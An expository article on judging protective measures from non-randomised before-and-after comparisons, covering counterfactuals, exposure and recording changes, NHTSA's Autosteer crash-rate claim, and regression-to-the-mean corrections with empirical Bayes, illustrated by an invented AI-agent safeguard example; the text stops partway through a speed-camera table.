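# Estimating the effect of protective measures from non-randomised historical comparisons

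## What a before-and-after comparison is meant to show

A before-and-after comparison is a way to judge whether a protective measure works. An analyst counts the harm in some units, such as road junctions, hospital wards or installations of an AI system, during a period before the measure and a period after it, and attributes the change to the measure. A protective measure is anything people introduce to make a harm rarer or less severe, such as a speed limit, a vaccine or a filter on a chatbot's output. When the harm would come from an AI system, the measure is usually called a safeguard. Such comparisons are common in road safety, medicine and public policy, largely because the numbers already exist and nobody has to run an experiment.

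The earlier count is only a stand-in for what would have happened without the measure. Hauer (1988), in *Research on the effect of road safety measures*, reduced all research of this kind to two questions: how safe the junction (or road, or driver) is with the measure in place, and how safe it would have been without it. Counting answers the first question, but Hauer wrote that researchers have a variety of designs with which to "guess" the answer to the second.

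### The effect and the counterfactual

The effect of a protective measure is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same cases over the same period without the measure. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote this difference as Y_t(u) − Y_c(u), where u is a unit, Y_t(u) is its outcome under the treatment t and Y_c(u) is its outcome under the control condition c. Each unit gets either t or c during a given period, so only one of the two outcomes occurs and nobody can observe the difference. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. More data of the same kind will not solve it, because the missing outcome never occurred.

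The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. The transplant killed him only if he would otherwise have been alive that day, and no hospital record contains that information. The book then supposes that both outcomes are known for all 20 members of his family. Ten would die with a transplant and ten would die without one, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant changes the outcome for 12 of the 20, killing six and saving six. Analysts can hope to estimate average effects, but a measure with no average effect may still do a lot of good in some units and a lot of harm in others.

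The definition also requires some decisions that people tend to skip. An effect is always relative to an alternative, as Holland stressed, and "without the measure" rarely means that nobody does anything. If a company would otherwise have had staff check an AI system's actions by hand, the counterfactual includes those checks. A measure can also have several versions. If one team sets a filter strictly and another sets it loosely, "the effect of the filter" has no single value. Units can also affect one another, which *Causal Inference* calls interference. If attackers who meet a safeguard at one installation move to the next, the effect of protecting the first depends on whether the second is also protected.

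### An invented example

A hypothetical company runs 100 deployments of an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own. Over six months, the company records 200 incidents. It then adds a safeguard to the ten deployments with the most incidents, which account for 60 of the 200. Over the next six months, incidents in those ten fall to 30, while incidents in the other 90, which have no safeguard, rise from 140 to 144.

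A before-and-after comparison uses the earlier count of 60 incidents as the counterfactual, the number the ten would have logged in the later period without the safeguard. This gives a rate ratio (the harm rate with the measure divided by the rate without it) of 30/60, or 0.5, which is a 50% cut. The company's log would be the same whether or not the counterfactual was really 60. If the ten would have logged 60 incidents again, the safeguard prevented 30. If they would have dropped to 30 anyway, it prevented none. If customers were using the agent more and more, so that the ten were heading for 90 incidents, it prevented 60, and the 50% estimate is too low.

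### Three substitutes for the missing number

Analysts cannot observe the counterfactual, so they substitute something they can observe: the same units earlier, other units earlier, or other units at the same time.

A before-and-after comparison compares units that have the measure with the same units at an earlier time, without it. Holland identified two assumptions this requires. The outcome without the measure must not depend on when it is observed, which he called temporal stability, and the earlier period without the measure must not have changed how the unit behaves later. These assumptions are safe for a light switch but much less safe for a road or a hospital. Still, Campbell (1969) pointed out in *Reforms as Experiments* that when a government applies a reform to everyone at once, the record of previous years is the only comparison left. His example was Connecticut's crackdown on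 speeding, which began after a record number of road deaths in 1955. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 in a year, and the governor announced that 40 lives had been saved. That figure assumes that 324 people would also have died in 1956 without the crackdown. Campbell listed other things that might have lowered the toll, including a dry year and wider use of seat belts. He and his colleague Ross eventually concluded that the crackdown had done some good, but they needed data from a longer run of years to reach that conclusion.

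Medical researchers call a comparison group made up of other units observed earlier a historical control. For example, patients on a new drug may be compared with patients whom the same hospital treated before the drug arrived. This comparison requires similarity between the two groups of patients as well as stability over time. *Comparing like with like* (Chalmers, 2001) quotes at length a 1918 report on diphtheria by the German physician Adolf Bingel. Bingel thought it inadmissible to give one serum for a year, another the next year, and then compare the results, because diphtheria epidemics changed too much in character from one year to the next.

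Comparing protected units with unprotected ones over the same period removes the problem of conditions changing over time, since both groups experience the same weather and the same epidemic. The analyst must instead assume that the two groups would have fared alike without the protection, which is doubtful whenever somebody had a reason to protect some units and not others.

The substitutes can disagree badly. In the invented example the ten protected deployments log 3 incidents each in the second half-year, and the verdict on the safeguard depends on what one divides by:

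| Stand-in for the counterfactual | Incidents per deployment | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The same ten, first half-year | 6.00 | 0.50 |
| The other 90, first half-year | 1.56 | 1.93 |
| The other 90, second half-year | 1.60 | 1.88 |

On the first line, the safeguard appears to halve incidents, but on the other two it appears to nearly double them. The doubling isn't credible, because the company picked these ten for being bad already. That choice also makes the first line less reliable, though this is less obvious.

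### What the observed difference contains

A little algebra makes the damage explicit. Add and subtract the counterfactual, and the observed difference splits into two parts:

observed difference = effect on the protected units + (harm the protected units would have had anyway − harm in the comparison)

Holland derived a version of this split for a measure that has the same effect on every unit. Without that assumption, the split still holds if the first term is the average effect among the units that got the measure. The bracketed term is entirely error. In the invented example, the naive reading gives −30 = effect + (counterfactual − 60), which is one equation with two unknowns, so determining the bracketed term requires an argument based on something other than the two counts.

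The bracket can differ from zero for several reasons. One is that the periods may differ. Campbell distinguished outside events that fall between the two measurements, which he called history, from drifts that would have happened anyway, which he called maturation. Road researchers worry about both, and *Before–After Evaluations*, a chapter on road-safety methods, lists changes in traffic volume and time trends among the things that can change crash counts at a treated site. Another reason is selection. People tend to protect the units that have just had a terrible year, and units picked for an extreme record tend to have a less extreme one next time even if nobody intervenes (regression to the mean). A third is confounding, the distortion that arises when something affects both who gets the measure and how much harm occurs. For instance, managers who adopt a safeguard early may also supervise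 their systems more closely, and a comparison with other teams would then include the effect of the supervision in the estimate for the safeguard.

So far the harm itself has been at issue. Analysts work with recorded harm, and the recording can change as well. Campbell's word for this was instrumentation. A safeguard that comes with better logging may push the count of incidents up while the true number goes down; a team that expects blame for incidents may stop writing down the small ones. Put together:

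recorded difference = effect + error from differing periods + error from selection + error from confounding + error from changed recording + chance

The split helps keep track of errors, but its categories overlap. For example, choosing units for their bad records could fall under selection or confounding, and an analyst should count it only once. Errors can also raise or lower the estimate, so they can offset or add to one another.

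A significance test addresses only one item in this sum, chance, as Campbell noted. If incidents occur independently of one another, a fall from 60 to 30 is about three standard errors, which is highly significant on a routine test. But that test assumes that nobody chose the ten deployments because they had 60 incidents.

### What randomisation does, and why it is often missing

If a lottery determines which units get the measure, whether a unit gets it is unrelated to how much harm the unit would have had without it. Holland called this independence. The bracketed term in the equation is then zero on average, and the unadjusted difference in harm between the two groups estimates the effect.

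The Victorian army surgeon Thomas Graham Balfour tested whether belladonna prevented scarlet fever among the boys of a military orphanage. According to Chalmers, he took a list of 151 boys who had apparently not had the disease and gave belladonna to every other boy, so that 76 received it and 75 did not. Two boys in each group fell ill. Balfour thought the numbers were too small to settle whether belladonna worked, but added that if he had given it to all the boys, he would probably have credited it with ending the epidemic. In Chalmers's view, strict alternation removes selection bias as effectively as random allocation does, but random numbers make it harder for doctors to foresee the next allocation and steer a favoured patient away from it.

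Randomisation also covers differences between groups that nobody has thought of. Kunz and Oxman (1998), in *The unpredictability paradox*, call it the only means of controlling for unknown and unmeasured differences. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that someone has measured. Balance is expected in large samples, according to the panel discussion *Rethinking the pros and cons of randomized controlled trials and observational studies*, but a draw of ten deployments out of 100 could easily leave one very troublesome deployment on one side. Randomisation also does not stop people from recording harm differently in the two groups. Bingel guarded against that separately by giving half his patients ordinary horse serum and not telling his assistants which serum was which.

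Some researchers dispute how much randomisation matters in practice. Howick and Mebius (2014), in *In search of justification for the unpredictability paradox*, note that a 2011 review found no significant average difference between the results of adequately and inadequately randomised trials. They object that no finding could refute the reviewers' fallback claim, that the results differ but in an unpredictable direction. The objection seems fair, but an average difference near zero is weak evidence that any single estimate is accurate, because large errors in opposite directions would also average out. The equation shows only that the bracketed term can differ from zero without randomisation. Its size has to be estimated from data, and the evidence on historical controls in particular is not reassuring.

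Most protective measures never get a randomised trial. In road safety, Hauer notes in *Observational before-after studies in road safety* that people almost never apply treatments to sites at random. One reason for the lack of trials is that the harm can be too rare. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a trial with 100,000 sessions in each group would average one event without the measure and half an event with it, even if the measure worked very well and halved the risk. Black (1996) estimated in *Why we need observational studies to evaluate the effectiveness of health care* that a trial of infants' sleeping position to prevent cot death would have needed a few hundred thousand babies. He also describes the drug benoxaprofen, which was tested in trials on over 3,000 patients but was withdrawn two years after its launch, following reports of serious side effects that included 61 deaths.

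Ethics is another obstacle. Black doubted that any ethics committee in an industrialised country would let researchers draw lots for places in intensive care. Decisions also may not wait for a trial to finish, and *Observational studies of treatment effectiveness in neurology* gives timeliness as one reason why researchers analyse existing records while trials are still running. Sometimes the measure is already in force everywhere, leaving nobody to randomise. Sometimes the people in charge do not want a clear answer, and Campbell thought that administrators who had promised success had good reason to prefer ambiguous results.

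None of this applies strongly to the invented company, because it could have chosen at random which ten of its 20 worst deployments got safeguards. The other ten would have shown what happens to bad deployments without them.

### Questions to put to the 50%

How much to trust a comparison without randomisation is a point on which experienced people differ. Elvik (2002) holds that nobody should ever trust a simple before-and-after study of a road-safety measure that controls for no confounding factors. Campbell was more lenient. He did not think the mere possibility of another explanation was enough to sink a result, and asked critics for rival explanations that were plausible in the case at hand, which one could then go and check. Black adds that some effects are so dramatic that confounding hardly matters, insulin for diabetes being one of his examples. A halving of incidents in ten deployments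 picked for their bad records is nowhere near that, so the invented company would have to go through the rivals:

- Did "incident" mean the same thing in both half-years, and did the same fraction of incidents reach the log?
- Did the ten deployments do the same amount of work? If their use halved, 30 incidents is the old rate.
- How far would the ten have fallen back without any safeguard, given that the company chose them at their worst?
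- What else changed between the two periods? There might have been a new version of the model, different customers, or a stern email to the ten teams.
- Are the other 90 a fair guide to the ten? Their near-constant total counts against a general fall in incidents, but they started with about a quarter as many incidents each.
- Did the safeguard push any harm elsewhere? The rise from 140 to 144 is far too small to tell from chance.
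- Would the safeguard do as much for an ordinary deployment, with one or two incidents in six months, as for these ten?

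## Counting harm and exposure in the same way before and after

Before comparing any counts, an analyst has to define the measure, its start date, the unit, the harmful event and the exposure, and should do so without knowing how the result will come out. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or agent runs. For the invented company, the measure might be version 2 of the safeguard on its strict setting, and the start date might be the day it went live in each deployment. The unit might be one deployment, and the harmful event might be any action that fits a written definition of an incident. Exposure might be counted in completed runs of the agent.

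An analyst who defines the periods and the events after seeing the data can steer the comparison towards the hoped-for answer, for example by putting the start date right after the worst month or dropping a type of incident that went up. If the safeguard took three weeks to reach all ten deployments, those weeks belong to neither period, and it is better to exclude them before finding out how many incidents occurred in them.

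The event must also be defined the same way on both sides of the comparison. In a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal accuse Tesla of ignoring this in its figures for Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that still needs a supervising driver. Citing a Reuters investigation, they write that Tesla compared crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars with federal figures for crashes after which a vehicle was towed, a broader class that includes many milder crashes. If tow-away crashes were twice as common as airbag crashes, a car of average safety would appear twice as safe as average. The senators also object that Tesla attributes a crash to the system only if the system was on within the last five seconds before it, while the federal reporting rule goes back 30. Both senators are open critics of Tesla, but anyone can check such objections against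 the definitions.

### What a recorded count consists of

With the definitions settled, a recorded count is a product:

recorded events = exposure × harm rate × recording share

The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and the recording share is the fraction of harmful events that end up in the record. Suppose the invented company's ten deployments made 12,000 agent runs in the first half-year, one run in 100 caused an incident, and half of the incidents reached the log. That gives 12,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 60. The safeguard is supposed to lower the harm rate, but a fall in any of the factors could have produced the later count of 30:

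| | Agent runs | Incidents per 100 runs | Recording share | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 12,000 | 1.0 | 50% | 60 |
| Later, if the safeguard halves the harm rate | 12,000 | 0.5 | 50% | 30 |
| Later, if customers halve their use | 6,000 | 1.0 | 50% | 30 |
| Later, if staff log half as many of the incidents | 12,000 | 1.0 | 25% | 30 |

Smaller changes can also add up. If each factor fell by a fifth, the count would fall from 60 to 31, and the company might not notice any one of these changes.

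Dividing the later period by the earlier one gives the correction:

rate ratio = ratio of recorded events ÷ (ratio of exposures × ratio of recording shares)

Incomplete recording biases the ratio of later to earlier harm only if the share of incidents recorded changes. A log that records 5% of incidents in both periods gives the right ratio on average, although the small numbers make it noisy. A much more complete log that goes from recording 80% to 95% overstates the ratio by 19%.

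Dividing by exposure assumes that a unit of exposure carries the same risk in both periods. But risk per mile differs between motorways and cities, and an agent run that moves money is riskier than one that renames a file. If customers took their riskier jobs elsewhere when the safeguard was introduced, the company could still count 12,000 runs and would credit the safeguard with the fall in incidents that the change in jobs caused. A protective measure can also reduce exposure directly, as when a safeguard irritates customers and drives them away. This lowers the total number of incidents, and whether it counts as success depends on whether the company wanted less harm overall or less harm per run.

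### The Autosteer claim

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) once got the exposure badly wrong in a comparison of this kind. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a lorry trailer near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. NHTSA investigated and found no defect. In its closing report, NHTSA (2017) also compared the rate of crashes with airbag deployments before and after cars received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. NHTSA reported that the crash rate had dropped by almost 40%. It showed the two rates, which BGR gave as 1.3 and 0.8 crashes per million miles, but not the numbers of crashes and miles used to calculate them.

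Quality Control Systems Corp., a data analysis firm in Maryland, asked for the data in February 2017 and sued in June, having received no decision. NHTSA refused in July, saying that releasing the data could harm Tesla competitively. The firm received the data in November 2018, 641 days after asking. Its analysis, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), gives 86 airbag deployments over 64.8 million miles before installation and 192 over 235.9 million miles after it. The rates are 1.33 and 0.81 per million miles, a rate ratio of 0.61 and a fall of 39%, so NHTSA had divided correctly, but there was a problem with the mileage figures.

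NHTSA had asked Tesla for the mileage at which each car received Autosteer. What it apparently got was two odometer readings, the last one before installation and the next one after it. When these agree, they give the mileage at installation. They agreed, with the rest of the mileage record complete, for only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars, or 13%. The firm sorted nearly all the cars by which readings existed:

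| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Deployments and miles before | Deployments and miles after | Rate per million miles, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, identical | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million | 0.76 and 1.21 |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million | 1.59 and 0.71 |
| Only the one after installation | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million | none and 0.59 |
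| Neither | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million | none and 0.77 |

The last two rows contain 18 crashes but no miles from before installation. Cars with only the later reading had been driven before they got Autosteer, but nobody had recorded how far, and NHTSA entered the unknown distance as zero while still counting the crashes. For cars with neither reading, it assumed that Autosteer had been there from the start, which cannot be true of the three that crashed before getting it. Leaving out just those 18 crashes lowers the "before" rate from 1.33 to 1.05 and the apparent reduction from 39% to about 22%.

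The cars with a gap are a bigger problem. They covered roughly 58 million miles between the two readings, about 2.6 times as many as NHTSA counted for them before installation, and NHTSA assigned these miles to neither period. The crash rate in this group fell by 77% if all of these miles came after installation, but rose by about 60% if they all came before. The data do not show how the miles were split, though Quality Control Systems Corp. found them concentrated among the cars with the fewest recorded miles before installation, and took this as a sign that the "before" period was missing more of its exposure.

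Even if the same number of miles had been missing from both periods, the gap would have made Autosteer look more effective, because the "before" period had far fewer recorded miles. Adding 10 million miles to each period would lower the "before" rate by 13% and the "after" rate by only 4%.

### Why the complete data do not show harm either

Among the 5,714 cars with exact mileage, the crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed. *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*, published by Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy whose founder often works with the analysis's author, presents this as the opposite of NHTSA's finding. That is correct, but the 59% figure is not necessarily a good estimate of Autosteer's effect.

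The rise is based on 96 crashes. If the crashes were independent, a standard 95% interval for the rate ratio runs from about 1.04 to 2.4, which only just excludes no change. After installation, these cars crashed 1.21 times per million miles, compared with 0.70 for all the other cars in the data, which also had Autosteer. Something other than Autosteer must explain that difference, such as the drivers, the roads or the quality of the records, and nobody knows whether it also affected the change over time.

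NHTSA looked only at cars that had Autopilot, so its data left out any car wrecked before Autopilot came out, along with that car's crash. This makes the "before" period look safer than it was. Quality Control Systems Corp. found it remarkable that 83 of the 86 cars with an airbag crash before installation were back on the road afterwards. Leaving out wrecked cars would help to produce that pattern.

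Other flaws bias the comparison in Autosteer's favour. Some of the early miles date from before Tesla switched on automatic emergency braking. That feature cuts rear-end crashes by 40%, according to insurance research cited in NHTSA's own report. The firm also ran a regression in which cars with more miles had lower odds of a crash, the reverse of what one would expect. It suggested that the data might be too inaccurate, or that a crash takes a car off the road, which limits its mileage. The firm did not claim to have shown that Autosteer was dangerous, and wrote that it could not judge how trustworthy the data were.

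Neither the 40% fall nor the 59% rise deserves much weight. Quality Control Systems Corp. cites a more modest result from insurance claims. The Highway Loss Data Institute found 13% fewer collision claims for Teslas with Autopilot enabled, and no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

### Installation is not use

According to a footnote in the 2017 report, the rates cover all miles before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on. Even with perfect mileage data, comparing them would therefore have measured the effect of having Autosteer in the car rather than the effect of steering with it. The effect of having it is a narrower question than most readers had in mind, but it is reasonable to study, and a regulator may care about it most, since drivers may behave differently simply because the feature is there.

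The 40% figure looks doubtful from the start because, if Autosteer does nothing while it is off, it can prevent only crashes that would have happened while it was on. To cut all airbag crashes by 39%, drivers would have had to use it in the situations that produced at least 39% of those crashes. If the share was exactly 39%, Autosteer would have had to prevent every one. Tesla's manual told owners to use it only on highways and limited-access roads. The same limit applies to any AI safeguard that staff can switch off. If half the incidents happen in runs that bypass the safeguard, it can prevent at most the other half.

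After another fatal Autopilot crash in March 2018, Tesla again cited the reduction as a finding of the US government. NHTSA then distanced itself from that reading. According to Insurance Journal (2018), the agency called its calculation a "cursory comparison" that had not checked whether Autosteer was on or assessed its effectiveness. NHTSA had wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more, which could have justified a closer look. A rough calculation is sensible for that purpose, but the missing miles made this one particularly unsuitable, because they inflated the "before" rate and so could have hidden the kind of increase NHTSA was looking for.

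When the reanalysis came out in 2019, NHTSA said it was reviewing the work and would comment as appropriate, Claims Journal reported. Tesla replied that the data covered only about 0.5% of the miles its cars had driven by then. That would be an equally good reason to distrust the 59% and the 40%, since both came from the same data.

NHTSA later investigated Autopilot again, but its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives no new estimate to replace the 40%. The agency instead reviewed 956 individual crashes. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had not done enough to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla issued a recall in December 2023. Reviews of individual crashes show how they happen and don't require mileage data, but they can't show whether Autopilot increases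 or reduces the number of crashes.

The same document explains why a crash rate could not be calculated. Tesla automatically receives data on a crash only if the car has a mobile signal and its antenna survives, and then mostly when an airbag or similar device has deployed. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police report. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had missed. The agency now requires manufacturers to report certain crashes but, as the Office of Senator Markey points out, not how far their cars have driven, so a rate cannot be calculated from those reports either.

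### When the measure changes the record

In the Autosteer case, the main problem was exposure. The share of events that get recorded is harder to estimate, because unrecorded events don't appear as blank cells in the data. It is also the factor that a protective measure is most likely to change by itself.

Better logging can raise the number of recorded incidents even when harm has not increased. After a Dutch hospital put an "incident button" into its electronic patient records, intensive-care staff reported as many adverse drug events in 12 weeks as in the previous 12 months, according to *Improving error reporting at the ICU*. The reporting rate rose more than fourfold, but there is no reason to think that harm from drugs rose as much. An AI safeguard that also detects dangerous actions can have the same effect. If it blocks an action and logs the attempt, the company will have records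 of events that would previously have gone unseen, so it has to count blocked attempts separately from completed harm.

A reporting duty or a campaign changes the count more slowly. In *A Quality Improvement Initiative to Improve Patient Safety Event Reporting by Residents*, a campaign to get junior doctors to report safety events raised the average from 15 reports a month to 29. Reports then dropped in April 2020, when the pandemic briefly took the doctors out of clinical work and the hospital had far fewer patients. These changes reflect more recording and then less exposure, so they don't show whether care had become safer.

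Outside scrutiny can raise the number of reported incidents while the underlying risk falls. In 2009 the Dutch health care inspectorate began checking how homes for older people handled medication, and found serious risks. *Understanding the impact of supervision on reducing medication risks* (Vermeulen, Kleefstra and colleagues, 2017) looked at ten of the 93 homes the inspectorate visited. In 2010 inspectors marked 52 of 115 items (45%) in these ten homes as risks, such as poor storage or untrained staff. A year later they marked 20 (17%). Yet the homes' own reports showed a sharp rise between 2009 and 2010 in the share of residents with a medication incident. Staff told the researchers that people had become less afraid of punishment and more willing to report. One care manager recalled that the earlier low numbers had mainly meant that employees were not reporting their errors.

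That explanation is plausible, and the inspections are valuable because they didn't depend on what staff chose to report. But the inspectors scored working practices rather than injuries, the two sets of figures cover slightly different years, and the explanation comes from ten interviews. Reported incidents also rose in a benchmark group of other homes, so the visits cannot account for all of the increase. The safest conclusion is that a rise in reports is compatible with an improvement in safety.

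The number of recorded incidents can rise even when the true number falls, a possibility that matters in a dispute over American air traffic control. In July 2008 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to let controllers report safety problems without fear of punishment. Recorded operational errors, in which a controller fails to keep aircraft far enough apart, rose from 1,234 in the 2009 fiscal year to 1,887 in 2010, according to a report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2012). The FAA attributed most of this 53% rise to better reporting. If traffic and the true error rate had stayed the same, the share of errors that were recorded would have had to rise by 53%, for example from 50% to 76%.

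That could have happened. AIN's *DOT Report* (2013) notes that around 2010 the FAA also introduced software that detects aircraft flying too close together. However, The Japan Times' *U.S. air traffic control errors spike* (2013) reported that the inspector general had concluded in an audit that actual errors accounted for part of the increase. The software did not settle the question, because the FAA was reviewing only some of its alerts, according to the audit (DOT OIG, 2013). The counts of 1,234 and 1,887 could not resolve the disagreement, because both explanations fit them equally well.

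An analyst therefore needs information from outside the count. Deaths are hard to leave out of a record, so counting only deaths keeps the recording share near 100% in both periods, but makes the counts much smaller. Where a new logging system replaces an old one, running both for a few weeks shows how many more incidents the new one records. A company that keeps its raw data can also examine a random sample of runs from each period closely and check how many of the incidents it finds were in the log.

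Suppose the invented company did this and found that usage of the ten deployments had fallen by a tenth, while the recording share had risen from 50% to 60% because the safeguard came with better logging. If the harm rate had not changed, the recorded count would have risen by a factor of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. The rate ratio is therefore 0.50/1.08 = 0.46, a reduction of 54% rather than 50%. The 60 incidents recorded before the safeguard, at a share of 50%, correspond to 120 actual incidents. The 30 recorded afterwards, at a share of 60%, correspond to 50, from nine-tenths as much use.

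The correction is small only because the two changes shift the ratio in opposite directions. If the company had adjusted for usage but not for logging, it would have got 0.56, which is further from 0.46 than the raw figure was. The corrected ratio is also only as reliable as the sample. If the company knew only that the later recording share was between 45% and 75%, the rate ratio could be anything from 0.62 to 0.37. From here on, we assume that neither usage nor recording changed, so the rate ratio is 0.50 again.

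## When the worst cases are the ones protected

The invented company protected the ten deployments with the most incidents, and their total then fell from 60 to 30. Some of that fall would have happened without the safeguard. A deployment usually reaches the top of such a list through bad luck as well as a high underlying rate, and the bad luck does not carry over to the next period.

Suppose that one of the ten has a stable rate of four incidents per half-year. Its count will still vary. If incidents occur independently, it will log six or more in about one half-year in five, and two or fewer in about one in four. A company that protects only deployments with six or more incidents will pick this one only after an unlucky half-year. In the next half-year it will log four on average, even if the protection has no effect. This is regression to the mean, and it also affects low counts. Some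 of the deployments that logged nothing were just lucky, so as a group they will log more next time.

The same applies to a measure that follows a single bad spell, such as Connecticut's crackdown on speeding or a safeguard that a developer adds to an AI system after a prominent accident. If chance contributed to the bad spell, harm will probably fall afterwards even if the measure does nothing.

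### Roads that nobody had treated

Two years of accident records from Ontario show how large the effect can be. The province's highways, leaving out freeways, came to 20,762 sections of one kilometre each. Accidents on the whole network rose slightly from the first year to the second, but the sections with a bad first year improved:

| Accidents in the first year | Sections | Average in the second year | Change |
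|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,859 | 0.40 | rise |
| 1 | 4,457 | 0.83 | −17% |
| 3 | 791 | 1.84 | −39% |
| 5 | 160 | 3.21 | −36% |
| 7 | 62 | 4.97 | −29% |
| 10 or more (average 13.3) | 33 | 10.39 | −22% |

The 142 sections with seven or more accidents had a total of 1,264 in the first year and 907 in the second. An ineffective measure applied to exactly these sections would have appeared to prevent 28% of accidents.

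Road crews may have improved a few of the Ontario sections in between. Such improvements can't explain a drop in accidents in Sweden, where 2,637 rural junctions stayed physically unaltered from 1972 to 1978. Junctions with at least one injury accident in the first four years had 48% to 59% fewer in the next three, after adjustment for traffic and the unequal length of the periods.

In *The Magnitude of the Regression to the Mean Effect in Traffic Crashes*, De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues (2012) took advantage of a delay in a Belgian road programme. The Flemish government picked its most dangerous spots from crash records for 1997 to 1999. A spot qualified if it had at least three injury crashes and a severity score of 15, where a slight injury counted 1, a serious injury 3 and a death 5. Rebuilding only began in 2003, so 2000 to 2002 came after the selection but before any treatment. The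 researchers compared the two three-year periods at 169 intersections for all injury crashes, and at 143 for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. They used crashes at all Flemish intersections with regional roads to remove the general trend.

Injury crashes fell by 17% on average, and the researchers attributed about 9 percentage points of that fall to regression to the mean. Severe crashes fell by 50%, and they attributed 37 points of that to regression. The regression effect was larger at sites with worse records. Intersections with eight or more injury crashes a year improved by 18% through regression alone, while those with fewer than four improved by only 1.5%.

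The 9% and 37% may be somewhat high. When De Pauw and colleagues pooled the sites in a weighted analysis, the falls net of trend were 5% and 21%, and the 5% narrowly missed statistical significance. But that analysis gives more weight to sites with many crashes in the later period, which are the ones that improved least, so the pooled figures may well be too low. By either method, severe crashes fell by at least a fifth at intersections that had not been changed.

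Regression to the mean is not always this strong. De Pauw and colleagues also cite a comparison by Elvik in which it was 20–30% in three of seven cases and negligible in the other four, so an analyst has to estimate it for each case.

### Deriving the expected count

The usual estimate combines a unit's own record with the average of similar units. Deriving this estimate requires two assumptions, one about chance and one about how units differ.

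Let x be a unit's count in one period and λ its underlying rate per period. If incidents occur independently at a stable rate, x follows a Poisson distribution:

P(x given λ) = λ^x · e^(−λ) / x!

The underlying rates differ from unit to unit, and nobody can observe them directly. The second assumption is that they follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities that cannot be negative. With mean μ and shape φ, its density is proportional to

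λ^(φ−1) · e^(−λφ/μ)

A large φ means that all units have nearly the same rate, and a small φ means that they differ a lot. Bayes' theorem gives the distribution of λ for a unit with count x. It multiplies the two expressions, and the result is proportional to

λ^(φ+x−1) · e^(−λ(φ/μ+1))

This is another gamma distribution, now with shape φ + x. Its mean is the shape divided by the factor that multiplies λ in the exponent:

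expected count = (φ + x) / (φ/μ + 1)

The method is called empirical Bayes because the analyst estimates μ and φ from the data instead of assuming them in advance. The group's average count serves as μ. To find φ, the analyst uses the fact that counts vary for two reasons. Poisson chance contributes μ to the variance, and real differences between the units contribute μ²/φ:

variance = μ + μ²/φ

Statisticians call the second term overdispersion. A little rearranging makes the estimate easier to interpret:

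expected count = w · μ + (1 − w) · x, where w = μ/variance

The weight w on the group average is the share of the variance that comes from chance. If all the variation came from chance, w would be 1 and every unit's expected count would be the group average, however bad its record. If almost none of it did, w would be close to 0 and each unit's expected count would be close to its past count.

The same weight explains why severe crashes regressed so much more than injury crashes in general. It can be written as w = φ/(φ + μ), which approaches 1 as μ becomes small. When events are rare, most of the difference between two units' records is luck, unless their underlying rates differ enormously.

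### Correcting the 50%

In the first half-year, the invented company's 100 deployments had a mean of 2 incidents and a variance of 4. Chance accounts for 2 of the 4, so μ²/φ must equal 2, and φ = 2. The ten protected deployments averaged 6 incidents. A deployment with 6 has an expected count of

(2 + 6) / (2/2 + 1) = 4

Half the variance is due to chance, so half of the excess over the average disappears, and the ten should have had 40 incidents in the second half-year without the safeguard, not 60. This total does not depend on how the 60 incidents were spread among the ten, because the formula is linear in x. Dividing the 30 recorded incidents by 40 gives a rate ratio of 0.75, a reduction of 25% rather than the apparent 50%. Of the 30 incidents the safeguard seemed to prevent, 20 would not have happened even without it.

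Under the model, the company was also unlikely to be embarrassed by the result. Even if the safeguard had been useless, the ten would have improved by a third on average, with about a 99% chance of at least some improvement.

The gamma distribution is mostly a convenience, and a rule from the statistician Herbert Robbins doesn't need it. Under the Poisson assumption alone, the expected next count for a unit that had k incidents is k + 1 times the number of units that had k + 1 incidents, divided by the number that had k. For the Ontario sections with seven or more accidents, this rule predicts 830 accidents in the second year. The actual number was 907, and more than half of the gap reflects the general rise in accidents on the network. A plain before-and-after comparison would have used 1,264 as the expected number. But the rule needs many units. Among 100 deployments, only one or two might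 have seven incidents, and an estimate that depends on them would vary widely by chance.

De Pauw and colleagues tested empirical Bayes on the Flemish intersections, where the true effect was zero. After correction, injury crashes appeared to have risen by 3% and severe crashes by 11%, but neither change was significant. The researchers took this as confirmation that the method works, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because they got the group averages from a model of crashes in 2000 to 2003, years that include the period the method was supposed to predict.

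### Speed cameras before and after correction

Speed cameras are a good test of how much the correction matters, because authorities often install them where there have been many recent crashes. In *The national safety camera programme*, Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues evaluated British cameras in 38 areas, and an appendix by Mountain and Maher applied empirical Bayes to the 216 urban sites with enough data. Allsop (2010) reviewed those results in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*. Researchers at Newcastle University have made similar estimates for mobile cameras in the north of England. Thorpe and Fawcett (2017) covered 22 sites in *The Evaluation of Mobile Road Safety Cameras in North Yorkshire*. York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025) includes a larger Newcastle study and also quotes a result for Northumbria.

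| Sites | Outcome | Fall before correction | Fall credited to cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 fixed, urban Britain | All injury collisions | 19% | 17% |
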